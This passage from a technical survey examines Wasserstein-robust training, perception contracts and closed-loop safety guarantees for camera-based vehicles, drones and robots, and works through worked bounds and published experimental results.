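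The larger difficulty is that most of the measured shifts lie outside the ball. By the earlier estimates, even mild noise can move CIFAR-10 images several times farther than the Euclidean limit of 0.5 in the optimal-transport experiments. Experiments show that robust training can still help with such noise, but the theorems do not explain why. A shift that breaks a correlation can also lie far outside the ball, as in the two-feature example, where robust training made matters worse. For shifts to new places and populations, the distance from the training data is usually unknown.

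### Where to expect gains

For the lane estimator, robust training is most likely to help with sensor noise, mild blur and pixelation. The training radius should be small, because losing ten points of clean accuracy would outweigh any plausible gain. A Wasserstein penalty with a good inner search is worth trying alongside pointwise training, although the evidence for its advantage on corruptions so far comes from one set of experiments with small images.

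Neither kind of training is well suited to changes in brightness and contrast. Varying brightness and contrast directly in the training data is more natural, and the certificates of Kumar and colleagues cover some changes of this type.

If the training data contain a cue that may disappear, robust training with a Euclidean distance is more likely to hurt than help. It is better to label the groups, give more weight to the one the model does worst on, and add a Wasserstein ball around each group only if the data in it are likely to change. For a new region or season with no obvious cue of this kind, clean accuracy is the best available predictor of performance, so the most accurate model is the sensible default until data from the new setting arrive.

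## Turning a certified average into a perception contract

A bound on the average error does not guarantee that a vehicle stays in its lane, because the controller acts on one estimate after another and the harm an error does depends on where the vehicle is at that moment. A perception contract specifies, for each true state, how wrong perception may be without making the closed loop (the repeated cycle of estimating, steering and moving) unsafe.

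### The two conditions

Let $x$ be the true state and $o(x,e)$ the perception module's output in that state under environmental conditions $e$, such as light and weather. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract as a map $M$ that gives each state a set of allowed outputs and meets two conditions.

- **Conformance:** $o(x,e)\in M(x)$ for every state in a stated region and every environment in a stated set.
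- **Correctness:** the closed loop stays in a safe set $R$ even if the controller receives an arbitrary value from $M(x)$ at each step instead of the module's output.

Conformance and correctness together imply that the real system is safe. If the loop with $M$ can reach the current state $x$, it can also reach the real system's next state, because the real estimate is in $M(x)$ by conformance. By correctness, every state that the loop with $M$ can reach is in $R$. The argument needs conformance at every state the real system visits. We don't know those states in advance, but a crude overestimate of them is enough.

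Suppose that a vehicle must stay within 0.9 metres of the lane centre and that at each step it steers back by half its estimated offset. If the true offset is $x$ and the estimate is $x+w$, the next offset is $(x-w)/2$. At the lane centre, an error of up to 1.8 metres keeps the vehicle within the limit. At an offset of 0.9 metres, an underestimate of more than 0.9 metres takes it past the limit. A contract that allows errors of up to 0.5 metres at every allowed offset is safe with a margin of 0.2 metres, because the next offset is at most 0.7 metres.

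Perception contracts developed from the approximate abstractions of perception that Hsieh, Li and colleagues proposed in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) introduced the contracts in their general form in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*. They point out that correctness can be proved but conformance can only be tested, because nobody has a formal description of the images a camera can record in a given state.

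To build a contract, a learning algorithm proposes a decision tree that accepts all the safe pairs of true and estimated values in the data. A solver then looks for a pair that the tree accepts but that would make the controller break the invariant, a condition that must hold at every step and implies safety. Any such pair goes back to the learner as a counterexample.

They tried this on a simulated lane-tracking vehicle with 24,144 images, dividing the states into 40 regions. The first invariant required the vehicle to move closer to the centre at every step. Even a slight perception error can prevent this when the vehicle is almost at the centre, so they relaxed the requirement there. For speeds between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, the richer of their two contract languages gave a contract in all 40 regions. In ten of them, the network sometimes produced unsafe estimates, so it does not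 conform to the contract there. On new simulated drives, the contracts correctly classified about 99.9% of pairs as safe or unsafe in the other 30 regions, and 80% to 89% in these ten.

### Building contracts from samples

Li and colleagues use a simpler shape for $M(x)$, a ball whose centre and radius both depend on the state.

1. Choose a target conformance, a margin $h$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and compute the sample size $n=\ln(1/\delta)/(2h^2)$. A margin of 1% and $\delta=0.1\%$ require about 34,500 samples.
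2. Draw states and environments from a chosen sampling distribution and run the perception module on each.
3. Fit the centre by ordinary regression and the radius by quantile regression, which finds a radius that a given share of the errors stay below. For a target of 90%, that share is 91%.
4. Compute an overestimate of the states that the loop with $M$ can reach. If some of them lie outside $R$, split the set of starting states, drop the environments in which the estimates are worst, and fit again.

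The procedure ends with a set of environments for which the contract is correct, or with a counterexample. (The sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes a contract fixed before sampling, whereas step 3 fits it to the same samples. With so many samples and a simple contract, the error is probably small, and a fresh sample would remove it.)

They applied the procedure in simulation to an aircraft landing by camera and to a drone flying through gates.

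| | Aircraft landing | Drone race |
|---|---|---|
| State dimensions | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | ambient light, sun angle | ambient light, fog |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance on the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance along simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Unsafe flights in accepted conditions | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in rejected conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

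One group of the rejected conditions had almost normal ambient light, but the sun's glare made the scene too bright for the network to find the runway markings.

The definition requires conformance in every state and environment, which neither case study achieves, so the safety proof does not apply to the real module. The evidence for safety in the accepted conditions comes from the flights. At 95% confidence, the violation rate could be as high as 9.5% after thirty flights without a violation, or 14% after twenty.

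The same module also has two different conformance figures for the same contract, because the flights visit states in different proportions from the samples. Li and colleagues concede that their guarantee makes sense only if the sampling distribution stays the same in deployment, and they call for guarantees that are robust to shifts in that distribution.

### Correcting perception at run time

A contract maps the true state to allowed estimates, but a moving vehicle has only the estimate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore uses the preimage $M^{-1}(y)$, the set of states in which the contract allows the estimate $y$. The correction picks the riskiest state in that set, such as the one closest to the car in front, and gives the controller the corresponding observation. If the module conforms to the contract, the true state is in the set.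 The vehicle then stays safe if every control action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

They tested the correction on simulated cruise control and lane keeping, with three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 combinations were safe with perfect perception. With the real detectors, YOLOv8 and LaneNet, 45 were unsafe, all of them in fog or rain. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe, and the runs took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

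In the other 12, the logs showed that the true state had fallen outside the predicted set. Miao and colleagues had trained a network to predict the set directly from 5,000 recorded pairs, and on test data the predicted set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. They expect any method that learns the set from data to have the same problem.

### From a certified loss to a violation probability

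A Wasserstein certificate could relax the assumption of an unchanged distribution, because it holds throughout a ball of distributions. But it only bounds an average over states and images, whereas a contract must hold for every state.

Take the lane estimator and a contract of radius $r=0.5$ metres. Suppose that a certificate bounds its mean squared error by 0.01 square metres for every distribution $Q$ in the ball. By Markov's inequality,

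$$Q(|w|\ge r)=Q(w^2\ge r^2)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[w^2]}{r^2}\le\frac{0.01}{0.25}=4\%.$$

So at most 4% of frames violate the contract under any distribution in the ball. At 30 frames per second, that still allows up to 1.2 violations per second on average.

The certificate theorem requires a bounded loss, and the best cap on the squared error here is $r^2 = 0.25$ square metres. The argument still holds with this cap, since any error of 0.5 metres or more still has a loss of 0.25. The cap also keeps the sampling term small. For 10,000 independent frames at 99% confidence, that term adds 1.5 percentage points to the violation probability, compared with 6 points for a cap of 1 square metre.

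Doubling the contract radius to 1 metre reduces the bound to 1%, but in the steering example the contract is then no longer correct, because with errors that large a vehicle at the edge could leave its lane.

### A loss closer to the violation itself

Markov's inequality is exact only if every error is either zero or exactly 0.5 metres. The same argument works for any nonnegative loss that is at least 1 whenever $|w|\ge r$, because its average is then at least the violation probability. The scaled squared error $(w/r)^2$ and the fourth power $(w/r)^4$ both meet this condition, and the fourth power is much smaller for small errors.

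Suppose the estimator is wrong by 5 centimetres on every image, its output changes linearly with the image, and moving an image by the radius of the ball adds at most another 5 centimetres of error. An adversary who maximizes the squared error then spreads the budget evenly, so every image has an error of 10 centimetres. This gives the earlier mean squared error of 0.01 with no violations. An adversary who maximizes violations instead uses the whole budget to raise the error to 0.5 metres on 1.2% of the images. The table compares the certified bounds, with the penalty measured per squared metre of change in the estimate and both losses capped at 1.

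| Loss | Penalty | Bound on violations |
|---|---|---|
| $(w/r)^2$ | 8 | 4.0% |
| $(w/r)^4$ | 4.9 | 1.2% |
| $(w/r)^4$ | 24 | 6.0% |

With the right penalty, the fourth power recovers the true worst case almost exactly. But at a penalty of 4.9 the inner problem has two peaks, one close to the recorded image and one at an error of 0.5 metres. Ascent from the recorded image finds only the near one, and at a penalty of 2 this would produce a false bound of 0.5%. Guaranteeing a single peak requires a penalty of 24, which gives a worse bound than squared error does.

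The tighter loss is therefore worth certifying only if some method can also bound the far peak. This is usually infeasible for a large network, so the squared error is the safer choice.

### Averaging over states

An average violation rate of 4% over all states can mean 40% violations in a tenth of the states and none elsewhere, or a violation in every frame from the worst 4% of states. This matters because the states where the controller tolerates the least error are often rare in the data. If the recorded vehicle was more than 0.7 metres off centre in 4% of the frames, an estimator could fail in all of those frames and still satisfy the certificate.

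To fix this, we can certify each region of true offsets separately, as with the day and night images earlier. The violation probability is then at most the largest regional bound, however the vehicle divides its time between regions. Each region can also have its own contract radius. In the steering example, the tolerance is 1.8 metres at the centre and 0.9 metres at the edge. A certified squared error of 0.01 in each region therefore gives at most 0.3% violations at the centre and 1.2% at the edge.

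The next table gives the number of independent frames needed to keep the sampling term at 1.5 percentage points in every region at once, with 99% confidence overall.

| Regions | Frames per region | Frames in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| 40 | 18,000 | 720,000 |
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 25 million |

Most of the increase comes from repeating the sample in each region. Dividing a single camera offset into ten regions would take a reasonable number of samples, but dividing every dimension of a six- or twelve-dimensional state that way would take too many.

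A regional certificate is still an average over the positions and scenes within its region. Regional balls of budget $\rho$ also do not cover every distribution in an overall ball of budget $\rho$, because an adversary may concentrate the whole budget on one region. If that region holds a tenth of the data, the average transport cost inside it can reach $10\rho$, so its certificate needs a radius about 3.2 times as large.

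### What order infinity adds

In a Wasserstein ball of order infinity, no image moves farther than $\epsilon$. The worst-case violation probability is then the share of images for which some change of size at most $\epsilon$ violates the contract. A neural network verifier, which proves statements about all inputs within a set distance of a given one, can sometimes determine whether such a change exists for each image, without a penalty or Markov's inequality.

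This comes closer to what a contract requires. Once a verifier has proved an image safe, every version of it within $\epsilon$ conforms, whatever happens to the other images. No finite order gives this assurance, because the adversary can perturb other images less and move that image further than $\epsilon$.

The sampling term can also be smaller. If the verifier succeeds on all of 10,000 independent held-out images, the population violation rate under any such shift is below 0.05% at 99% confidence, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives a sampling term of 1.5 percentage points.

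But the result is still an average over the distribution that produced the recorded images, and the remaining 0.05% could all come from one rare and dangerous state. Covering every state would require so many recorded images that every possible image lies within $\epsilon$ of one with nearly the same offset, which is infeasible because images have so many pixels. The order-infinity Wasserstein ball also excludes any shift that moves even one image farther than the ball's radius.

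### Contracts that are probabilistic from the start

Another option is to define the contract so that it need not hold at every state. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, train a small network that takes the vehicle's state and the estimate and returns an ellipsoid meant to contain the true value. The contract's error is the probability that the true value lies outside the ellipsoid. The training loss combines a hinge function that bounds this violation from above with a penalty on the ellipsoid's volume, since an ellipsoid covering the whole space would always contain the true value.

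The theorem bounds the error by the average hinge loss plus terms for sampling and network size. With about 11,000 weights and 5,000 training examples, the size term is roughly 18 times the ratio of the network's Lipschitz constant to a parameter of the loss. The bound is useless unless that ratio is below about 0.06, so the useful evidence comes from experiments.

A small drone used the ellipsoids to land on a pad. It moved closer and measured again until the ellipsoid fit inside the target box, and it landed safely in all 10 trials. With a tiny fixed ellipsoid around each estimate, it failed in 9 of 10.

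They also tested the ellipsoids under a shift. Most of the perception error came from the delay between the camera and the system that tracked the drone, and a larger camera buffer increased that delay. Training used a buffer of 1.

| Buffer size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of true positions outside the ellipsoid | 0.19% | 0.93% | 2.05% | 4.07% | 11.05% |

(A rate of 0.19% requires more than 500 measurements, although the paper describes tests of about 300.) Sun and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the ellipsoids are not overly cautious. For a safety case, the rise means that a guarantee for one distribution became about 58 times worse after a software setting changed.

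This may be a better place for a Wasserstein ball than the image. The ellipsoid network has only about 15 inputs and could use smooth activations, so proving the inner maximum is far more realistic than for a camera network. Distances between estimates are also in metres. If each buffered frame delays the image by a sixtieth of a second, a drone moving at 1 metre per second misplaces the pad by roughly 1.7 centimetres per frame, which gives a natural radius. As with feature distances, the drawback is that measuring how far fog moves the estimates requires running the perception module in fog.

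Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, go further and make the whole safety claim probabilistic.

1. They divide the states into tiles and record how often each range of estimates occurs in each tile. Instead of one probability per range, they keep a confidence interval.
2. A model checker finds the lowest probability of a safe run over all the distributions that fit the intervals. Call it $1-\beta$.
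3. For a new environment, they collect fresh data and compute, tile by tile, a Bayesian probability that the new frequencies also fit the intervals.

Like a Wasserstein ball, the intervals define a set of distributions over which the safety bound holds. They describe estimates rather than images, and each state tile has its own intervals, so the first two steps work without averaging over states, which could hide a bad region.

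In a simulated task of steering to a waypoint, with 576 tiles and 200 estimates in each, the guaranteed probability of success ranged from 0.69 to 0.84, depending on the starting point. In the unshifted test environments, every run succeeded. Some of the gap between the guarantee and the observed success rate comes from the size of the tiles. In one comparison, the guaranteed probability rose from 0.036 to 0.9998 when the tile side shrank from 1 unit to 0.5. For a car climbing a hill using camera input, the guaranteed probability was 0.9991, but this was for starting states close to the goal and near top speed.

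The third step is less secure. Peper and colleagues report the median of the tile probabilities as the confidence for the whole system, because the minimum is too sensitive to tiles with little data. The median was 0.65 to 0.78 without a shift and zero under ten large shifts, so it detects large shifts well. They left smaller shifts out of the test because they could not label them clearly.

But the nested guarantee (with confidence $1-\gamma$, the system is safe with probability at least $1-\beta$) needs all the tiles to fit at once. A median of 0.78 allows almost half of them to fail. Even if every tile fit with probability 0.78, the chance that all 576 fit at once would be practically zero. The median therefore brings back the problem of averaging over states.

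The interval method requires recordings from a new environment before it gives any assurance there. A Wasserstein certificate doesn't require recordings, but it does require a reason to believe that the new environment lies inside the ball.

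## Keeping the closed loop inside the certified ball

A vehicle can leave the certified ball even on the same road and in the same weather as the recorded data, because its controller affects which images the camera records next. Suppose the lane estimator reads 0.2 metres too far left on every image. The controller steers right until the estimate is zero, so the vehicle settles 0.2 metres right of the centre. If the driver who recorded the data rarely drove there, the images are now unfamiliar to the estimator, so its error may grow and the vehicle may move farther out.

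### Data from one controller, images from another

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* that a controller built from data collected under another controller will face observations that differ from that data, and that any statistical bound on its performance has to account for this shift. They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a simplified vehicle that followed a fixed path using position estimates from dashboard images. One estimator was a small neural network trained on about 30,000 images taken close to the path.

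Two standard controllers, whose design ignored how the estimator's errors grow away from its training data, drove the vehicle off the path until perception and control both failed. A controller designed with a limit on its sensitivity to perception errors kept the vehicle near the training data.

A smaller change can also matter. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) simulated a robot crossing rooms with one to five chairs, using a pretrained network that draws a box around each chair. The planner picked each intermediate stop based on the cost of reaching it plus the remaining distance to the goal. The experiment raised the weight on the remaining distance from 1 to 10.

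The robot enlarged every box by a safety margin. Dixit and colleagues calibrated this margin in two ways on 400 other rooms, each for a miss rate of at most 15%. Averaging the misses over rooms and positions gave a margin of 0.05 metres. Counting a room as a miss if the network failed from any position in it gave 0.75 metres. The last column shows how far the robot's positions were from those used in calibration.

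| Calibration | Planner weight | Trials with a collision | Trials with a missed chair | KL divergence of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average over positions | 1 | 14% | 54% | 2.09 |
| average over positions | 10 | 2% | 64% | 2.72 |
| worst position in each room | 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.48 |
| worst position in each room | 10 | 0% | 2% | 2.04 |

With the average calibration, the new weight raised the miss rate but lowered the collision rate. Both can happen together because a missed chair matters only if the robot drives into it. With 100 rooms per setting, the 10-point rise in misses could be chance, but the fall in collisions is probably real. The table is good evidence that a planner setting can change safety, but weaker evidence of the direction of the change.

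Both miss rates for the average calibration are far above 15%, but the shift in positions explains only part of the excess. The calibration averaged over single positions, while a trial counted as a miss if the robot's map ever marked part of a chair as free space. The robot updated its map at least every half second, so each trial included many chances for that mistake.

### From one frame to a whole drive

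The same accumulation affects the lane estimator. The earlier certificate allowed at most 4% of frames to violate the contract. For a drive of 200 frames, the union bound, which adds up the per-frame violation probabilities, gives $200\times4\%=800\%$. The bound is uninformative once it reaches 100%, which happens after 25 frames, or less than a second of video.

The true probability of at least one violation could be anywhere from 4% to 100%. It is 4% if the same drives fail on every frame, and 99.97% if failures are independent across frames. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so failures probably cluster, but a per-frame certificate doesn't show whether they do.

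The union bound keeps the total violation probability below 1% only if each frame's probability is at most 0.005%. For the contract radius of 0.5 metres, Markov's inequality gives that per-frame bound only if the root-mean-square error is at most 3.5 millimetres, compared with 10 centimetres before. With Hoeffding's inequality at 99% confidence, the sampling term falls to 0.005% only after about 920 million independent frames. About 92,000 held-out images are enough if a verifier proves every one safe, but only for the order-infinity ball.

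The sum also requires the average of the 200 frame distributions to lie inside the ball, because the sum is 200 times the violation probability under that average. Whether it does depends on the errors made along the way, since the images at frame 150, for example, depend on the errors in the first 149 frames.

The worst-position calibration of Dixit and colleagues avoids the union bound by treating a whole room as one example. For each of the 400 rooms, they found the smallest margin that makes the boxes enclose every visible chair from all 2,000 positions the planner can use. They then chose a margin large enough for a new room with at least 85% probability. If the boxes are right from every position, the path's length and the planner's weights don't matter.

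This calibration kept 90% of trials safe for a four-legged robot in a real room with 30 different arrangements of chairs, while the average calibration led to missed chairs in every trial and collisions in half. The guarantee assumes that obstacles stay still and that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. The larger margin also narrows passages, leaving only 0.4 metres of usable width in one that was 1.8 metres wide.

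A Wasserstein certificate could treat whole roads as examples in the same way, with the worst loss over all vehicle positions as the loss. The ball would then cover changes in the roads themselves. The inner maximization would have to search over every image on a road at once, which looks infeasible for a camera network.

### A self-consistency argument

Small errors keep the vehicle near the data, which in turn keeps the errors small. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how to turn this circular dependence into a proof.

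Start two identical vehicles at the same point and subject them to the same wind and bumps. One steers by the lane estimator, and the other always receives its true offset. At each step, both steer back by a tenth of the offset they are given. If the estimator's error is $w_t$, the gap between the vehicles evolves as

$$g_{t+1}=0.9\,g_t-0.1\,w_t.$$

So the root-mean-square gap at the next step is at most 0.9 times the current one plus 0.1 times the root-mean-square error.

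Suppose that moving a vehicle sideways by one metre moves its example (the image together with the offset) by at most 5 units of distance. Suppose also that a certificate bounds the root-mean-square error by 0.1 metres, equivalent to the earlier mean squared error of 0.01, for every distribution within radius 0.5 of the second vehicle's distribution of examples.

1. At the start the gap is zero, so the first vehicle's images are at the centre of the ball and the error is at most 0.1 metres.
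2. If the gap at some step is at most 0.1 metres, pairing each vehicle's example with its partner's gives a transport plan with a root-mean-square distance of at most $5\times0.1=0.5$. The images are then inside the ball, and the error is again at most 0.1 metres.
3. The next gap is at most $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.1=0.1$ metres.

By induction, the gap never exceeds 0.1 metres and every frame's distribution stays in the ball.

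The argument depends on how quickly the certified error grows with the radius. Let the error be 0.05 metres at radius zero and increase by $s$ metres per unit of radius. A radius $\epsilon$ then works if $5\,(0.05+s\,\epsilon)\le\epsilon$.

| Growth $s$ of the certified error | Smallest radius that works | Bound on the gap (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
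| 0.20 | none | none |

Dean and colleagues prove a worst-case version of this argument for vehicles with known linear dynamics. Let $e$ be the largest perception error on a drive and $d$ the largest distance from the training states. The error is at most $R_0$ on the training data and grows by at most $S$ per unit of distance from it. The vehicle would stray by $D$ with perfect perception, and each unit of error adds at most $\Phi$. Then

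$$e\le R_0+S\,d,\qquad d\le D+\Phi\,e\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad e\le\frac{R_0+S\,D}{1-S\,\Phi},$$

provided that $S\Phi<1$ and the vehicle stays in the region where the slope bound holds. (The printed theorem omits the $S$ in front of $D$, which the proof requires.) The second row of the table is the case $R_0=0.05$, $S=0.5$, $\Phi=1$ and $D=0$, and the formula also gives 0.1.

This bound covers every frame of the drive, so it needs no union bound, but $S$ has to be a true bound on the slope. Dean and colleagues estimate $S$ by sampling densely around each training state. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the state but does not depend on the number of pixels. Their main analysis also assumes that the state alone determines the image, which excludes changes in weather.

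The condition $S\Phi<1$ is provably necessary for one class of systems. In the lane example, for instance, an estimator that always reports the centre of the lane has an error equal to the offset, so $S=1$. The controller therefore never corrects the offset, and a vehicle pushed aside by a bump never returns to the centre.

Unlike the theorem, the illustration bounds only the average gap at each step. By Markov's inequality, the gap can reach 0.5 metres with a probability of up to 4% at any step, so the union bound over 200 steps exceeds 1 and is again uninformative. The ball also has to be centred on the images that the perfectly informed vehicle would see. If a human driver recorded the data and typically drove 0.1 metres away from that vehicle's path, the radius has to grow by another 0.5.

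### The state is also the label

The illustration assumed a certificate, but a standard one does not apply here. The lane estimator's label is the vehicle's offset, and the two vehicles have different offsets whenever there is a gap between them. Under a label-preserving cost, the real images are therefore infinitely far from the centre of the ball, even if the gap is only a millimetre, unless the two offset distributions coincide.

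The cost therefore has to let the offset move. A natural choice for images $x$ and offsets $y$ is

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|^2+\kappa^2\,|y-y'|^2.$$

If moving one metre sideways changes the image by 4 units and $\kappa$ is 3 units per metre, the combined distance is $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$ units, as in the illustration.

But this ball also contains images paired with the wrong offset. An adversary with a radius of 0.5 can leave every image unchanged and shift every offset by $0.5/3\approx0.17$ metres. No estimator can detect the shift, so the worst-case root-mean-square error is at least 0.17 metres, and the required certificate of 0.1 metres cannot exist.

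Increasing the weight $\kappa$ on the offset does not help. The required radius is $0.1\sqrt{16+\kappa^2}$, so the adversary can always change the offsets by more than 0.1 metres without changing the images. This has the same effect as the estimator that always reports the centre, because the vehicle moves and the image does not show it.

The slope $S$ of Dean and colleagues avoids the problem because it compares only images that the camera would record at each state. An accurate estimator follows the vehicle as it moves, so its error can change slowly even when its output changes quickly. A Wasserstein ball could use the same idea by measuring distance in terms of the state and viewing conditions and using a simulator to generate the matching image. Its adversary could move the vehicle or dim the light, but could not pair an image with the wrong offset. The certificate would then depend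 on the simulator's accuracy and would no longer cover arbitrary changes to pixels.

Certifying each range of offsets separately, as described for contracts, only partly solves the problem, because the label-preserving cost still holds the distribution of offsets within each range fixed.

### Placing the ball on states, trajectories and disturbances

Several published guarantees avoid mismatched pairs because their Wasserstein balls contain no images. Their controllers take the state directly as input, so using them with a camera would still require a separate bound on perception errors.

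In *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control*, Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues (2026) use a low-level controller to keep the true state distribution inside the ball. A running system provides only one sample of its state at each moment, so they cannot estimate the distance between the true and predicted state distributions from data during the run. Their controller instead counteracts unknown forces well enough to keep this distance below a radius known in advance. A second radius, estimated from sensor data, covers uncertainty about the obstacles. The planner then chooses movements whose collision probability is at most $\beta$ for every distribution in a ball whose radius is the sum of the two.

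This replaces the induction in the illustration with a guarantee from control theory. It assumes that the unknown forces act through the same channels as the control input and that the obstacles do not react to the vehicle. The limit $\beta$ applies separately to each planning instant, so covering a whole drive still requires a union bound. The guarantee does not cover the time between instants.

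Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, treat a whole trajectory as one example. From recorded trajectories of a system with unknown dynamics, they fit one set of states for each time step, large enough to contain most of the trajectories even after each one moves by up to a distance $R$. Their theorem first bounds the probability that a new trajectory, moved by up to $R$, leaves the sets at any step. If this bound is $\bar\varepsilon$, then for every distribution within order-1 distance $\mu$ of the original,

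$$\text{probability of leaving the sets}\ \le\ \bar\varepsilon+\frac{\mu}{R}.$$

The extra term comes from the limit on transport. If trajectories move by at most $\mu$ on average, at most a fraction $\mu/R$ of them can move farther than $R$. With a tolerance of $R = 0.3$ and a shift of $\mu = 0.03$, the bound rises by 10 percentage points.

Because the bound covers all time steps together, it needs no union bound. But the sample must consist of independent trajectories from one distribution, and a new controller changes that distribution. The user must then record new trajectories or show that the change is within $\mu$. The size of a shift also depends on the distance used. A constant sideways shift of 0.1 metres over 200 steps has size 1.4 in the Euclidean norm, but 0.1 if the distance is the largest deviation at any step.

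They tested the theorem on a simulated system with two state variables over 25 steps, using 1,000 trajectories in each of five experiments. The test distribution had about 5% more spread and slightly different averages. The measured probability of leaving the sets was below the bound for all three set shapes they tried. They concede that the extra term can become large for very different distributions unless $R$ is adjusted.

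*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) places the ball around the distribution of disturbances, such as gusts of wind, that act on the system during a run. If the wind doesn't depend on how the vehicle steers, changing the controller doesn't move the ball. It does change the closed-loop map $M$, a matrix that turns the disturbances of a run into states and control inputs. If the cost is the length of this output vector, an order-1 shift of radius $\rho$ raises the expected cost by at most $\rho\,\|M\|$, where $\|M\|$ is the largest factor by which $M$ can stretch a vector. Training can then look for controllers with a small $\|M\|$.

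The PAC-Bayesian part accounts for finite data. It bounds the average cost of a controller drawn at random from a learned distribution, using its cost on the training runs plus a term that grows with the distance between that distribution and one fixed beforehand. The method requires known linear dynamics.

The test used a simple system with position and velocity over 10 steps. The radius of 0.08 was large enough to shift all 22 disturbance values by 0.85 standard deviations. After a shift chosen to lie within that radius, the robust bound held, as expected, but the ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound was invalid because it was below the measured cost at every sample size. The robust controller also had the lower cost. The robust bound applies to expected cost and does not limit the probability of an unsafe run.

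Perception errors depend on the image, and therefore on the state and the controller. Their distribution changes whenever the controller does, so they do not qualify as disturbances in this scheme.

### The 2018 reinforcement-learning experiment

Sinha and colleagues also applied their penalty to a controller that learns by trial and error. Q-learning estimates the long-term reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and updates this estimate after observing the next state. The robust version replaces the observed next state $\hat s$ with a worse one nearby,

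$$s'=\arg\min_s\ \big\{r(s)+\lambda\max_a Q(s,a)+\gamma\,c(s,\hat s)\big\},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ discounts future rewards.

The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 time steps. The controller used a lookup table of 30 pole angles by 15 angular speeds. In this version, the adversary ignored the term with $Q$ and lowered only the immediate reward, which depends on the pole's angle. An ordinary and a robust controller were trained on the original system, and then the system's physics was changed. The results table gives the average number of steps over 1,000 trials.

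| System | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

With a lighter pole, a longer pole or weaker gravity, both controllers balanced for all 400 steps. The robust controller also learned faster on the original system, possibly because the perturbations made it explore more.

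The gains are large, but the experiment has no certificate, because Sinha and colleagues did not compute a radius that contains the changed systems. They compared the method only with ordinary Q-learning because they had no fixed limit to give a competing adversary. The radius of the ball depends on the policy and changes during learning, which is the problem this section addresses.

According to the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard formulation now puts a separate Wasserstein ball around the next-state distribution for each state-action pair. The controller maximizes its reward while an adversary chooses the worst distribution in each ball. A new policy may visit different states, where different balls apply, but the balls themselves stay fixed, and the worst-case reward already accounts for the controller's effect on its own data. For a camera-based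 controller, someone would still have to specify a ball for each state, including states that the recorded data never reached.
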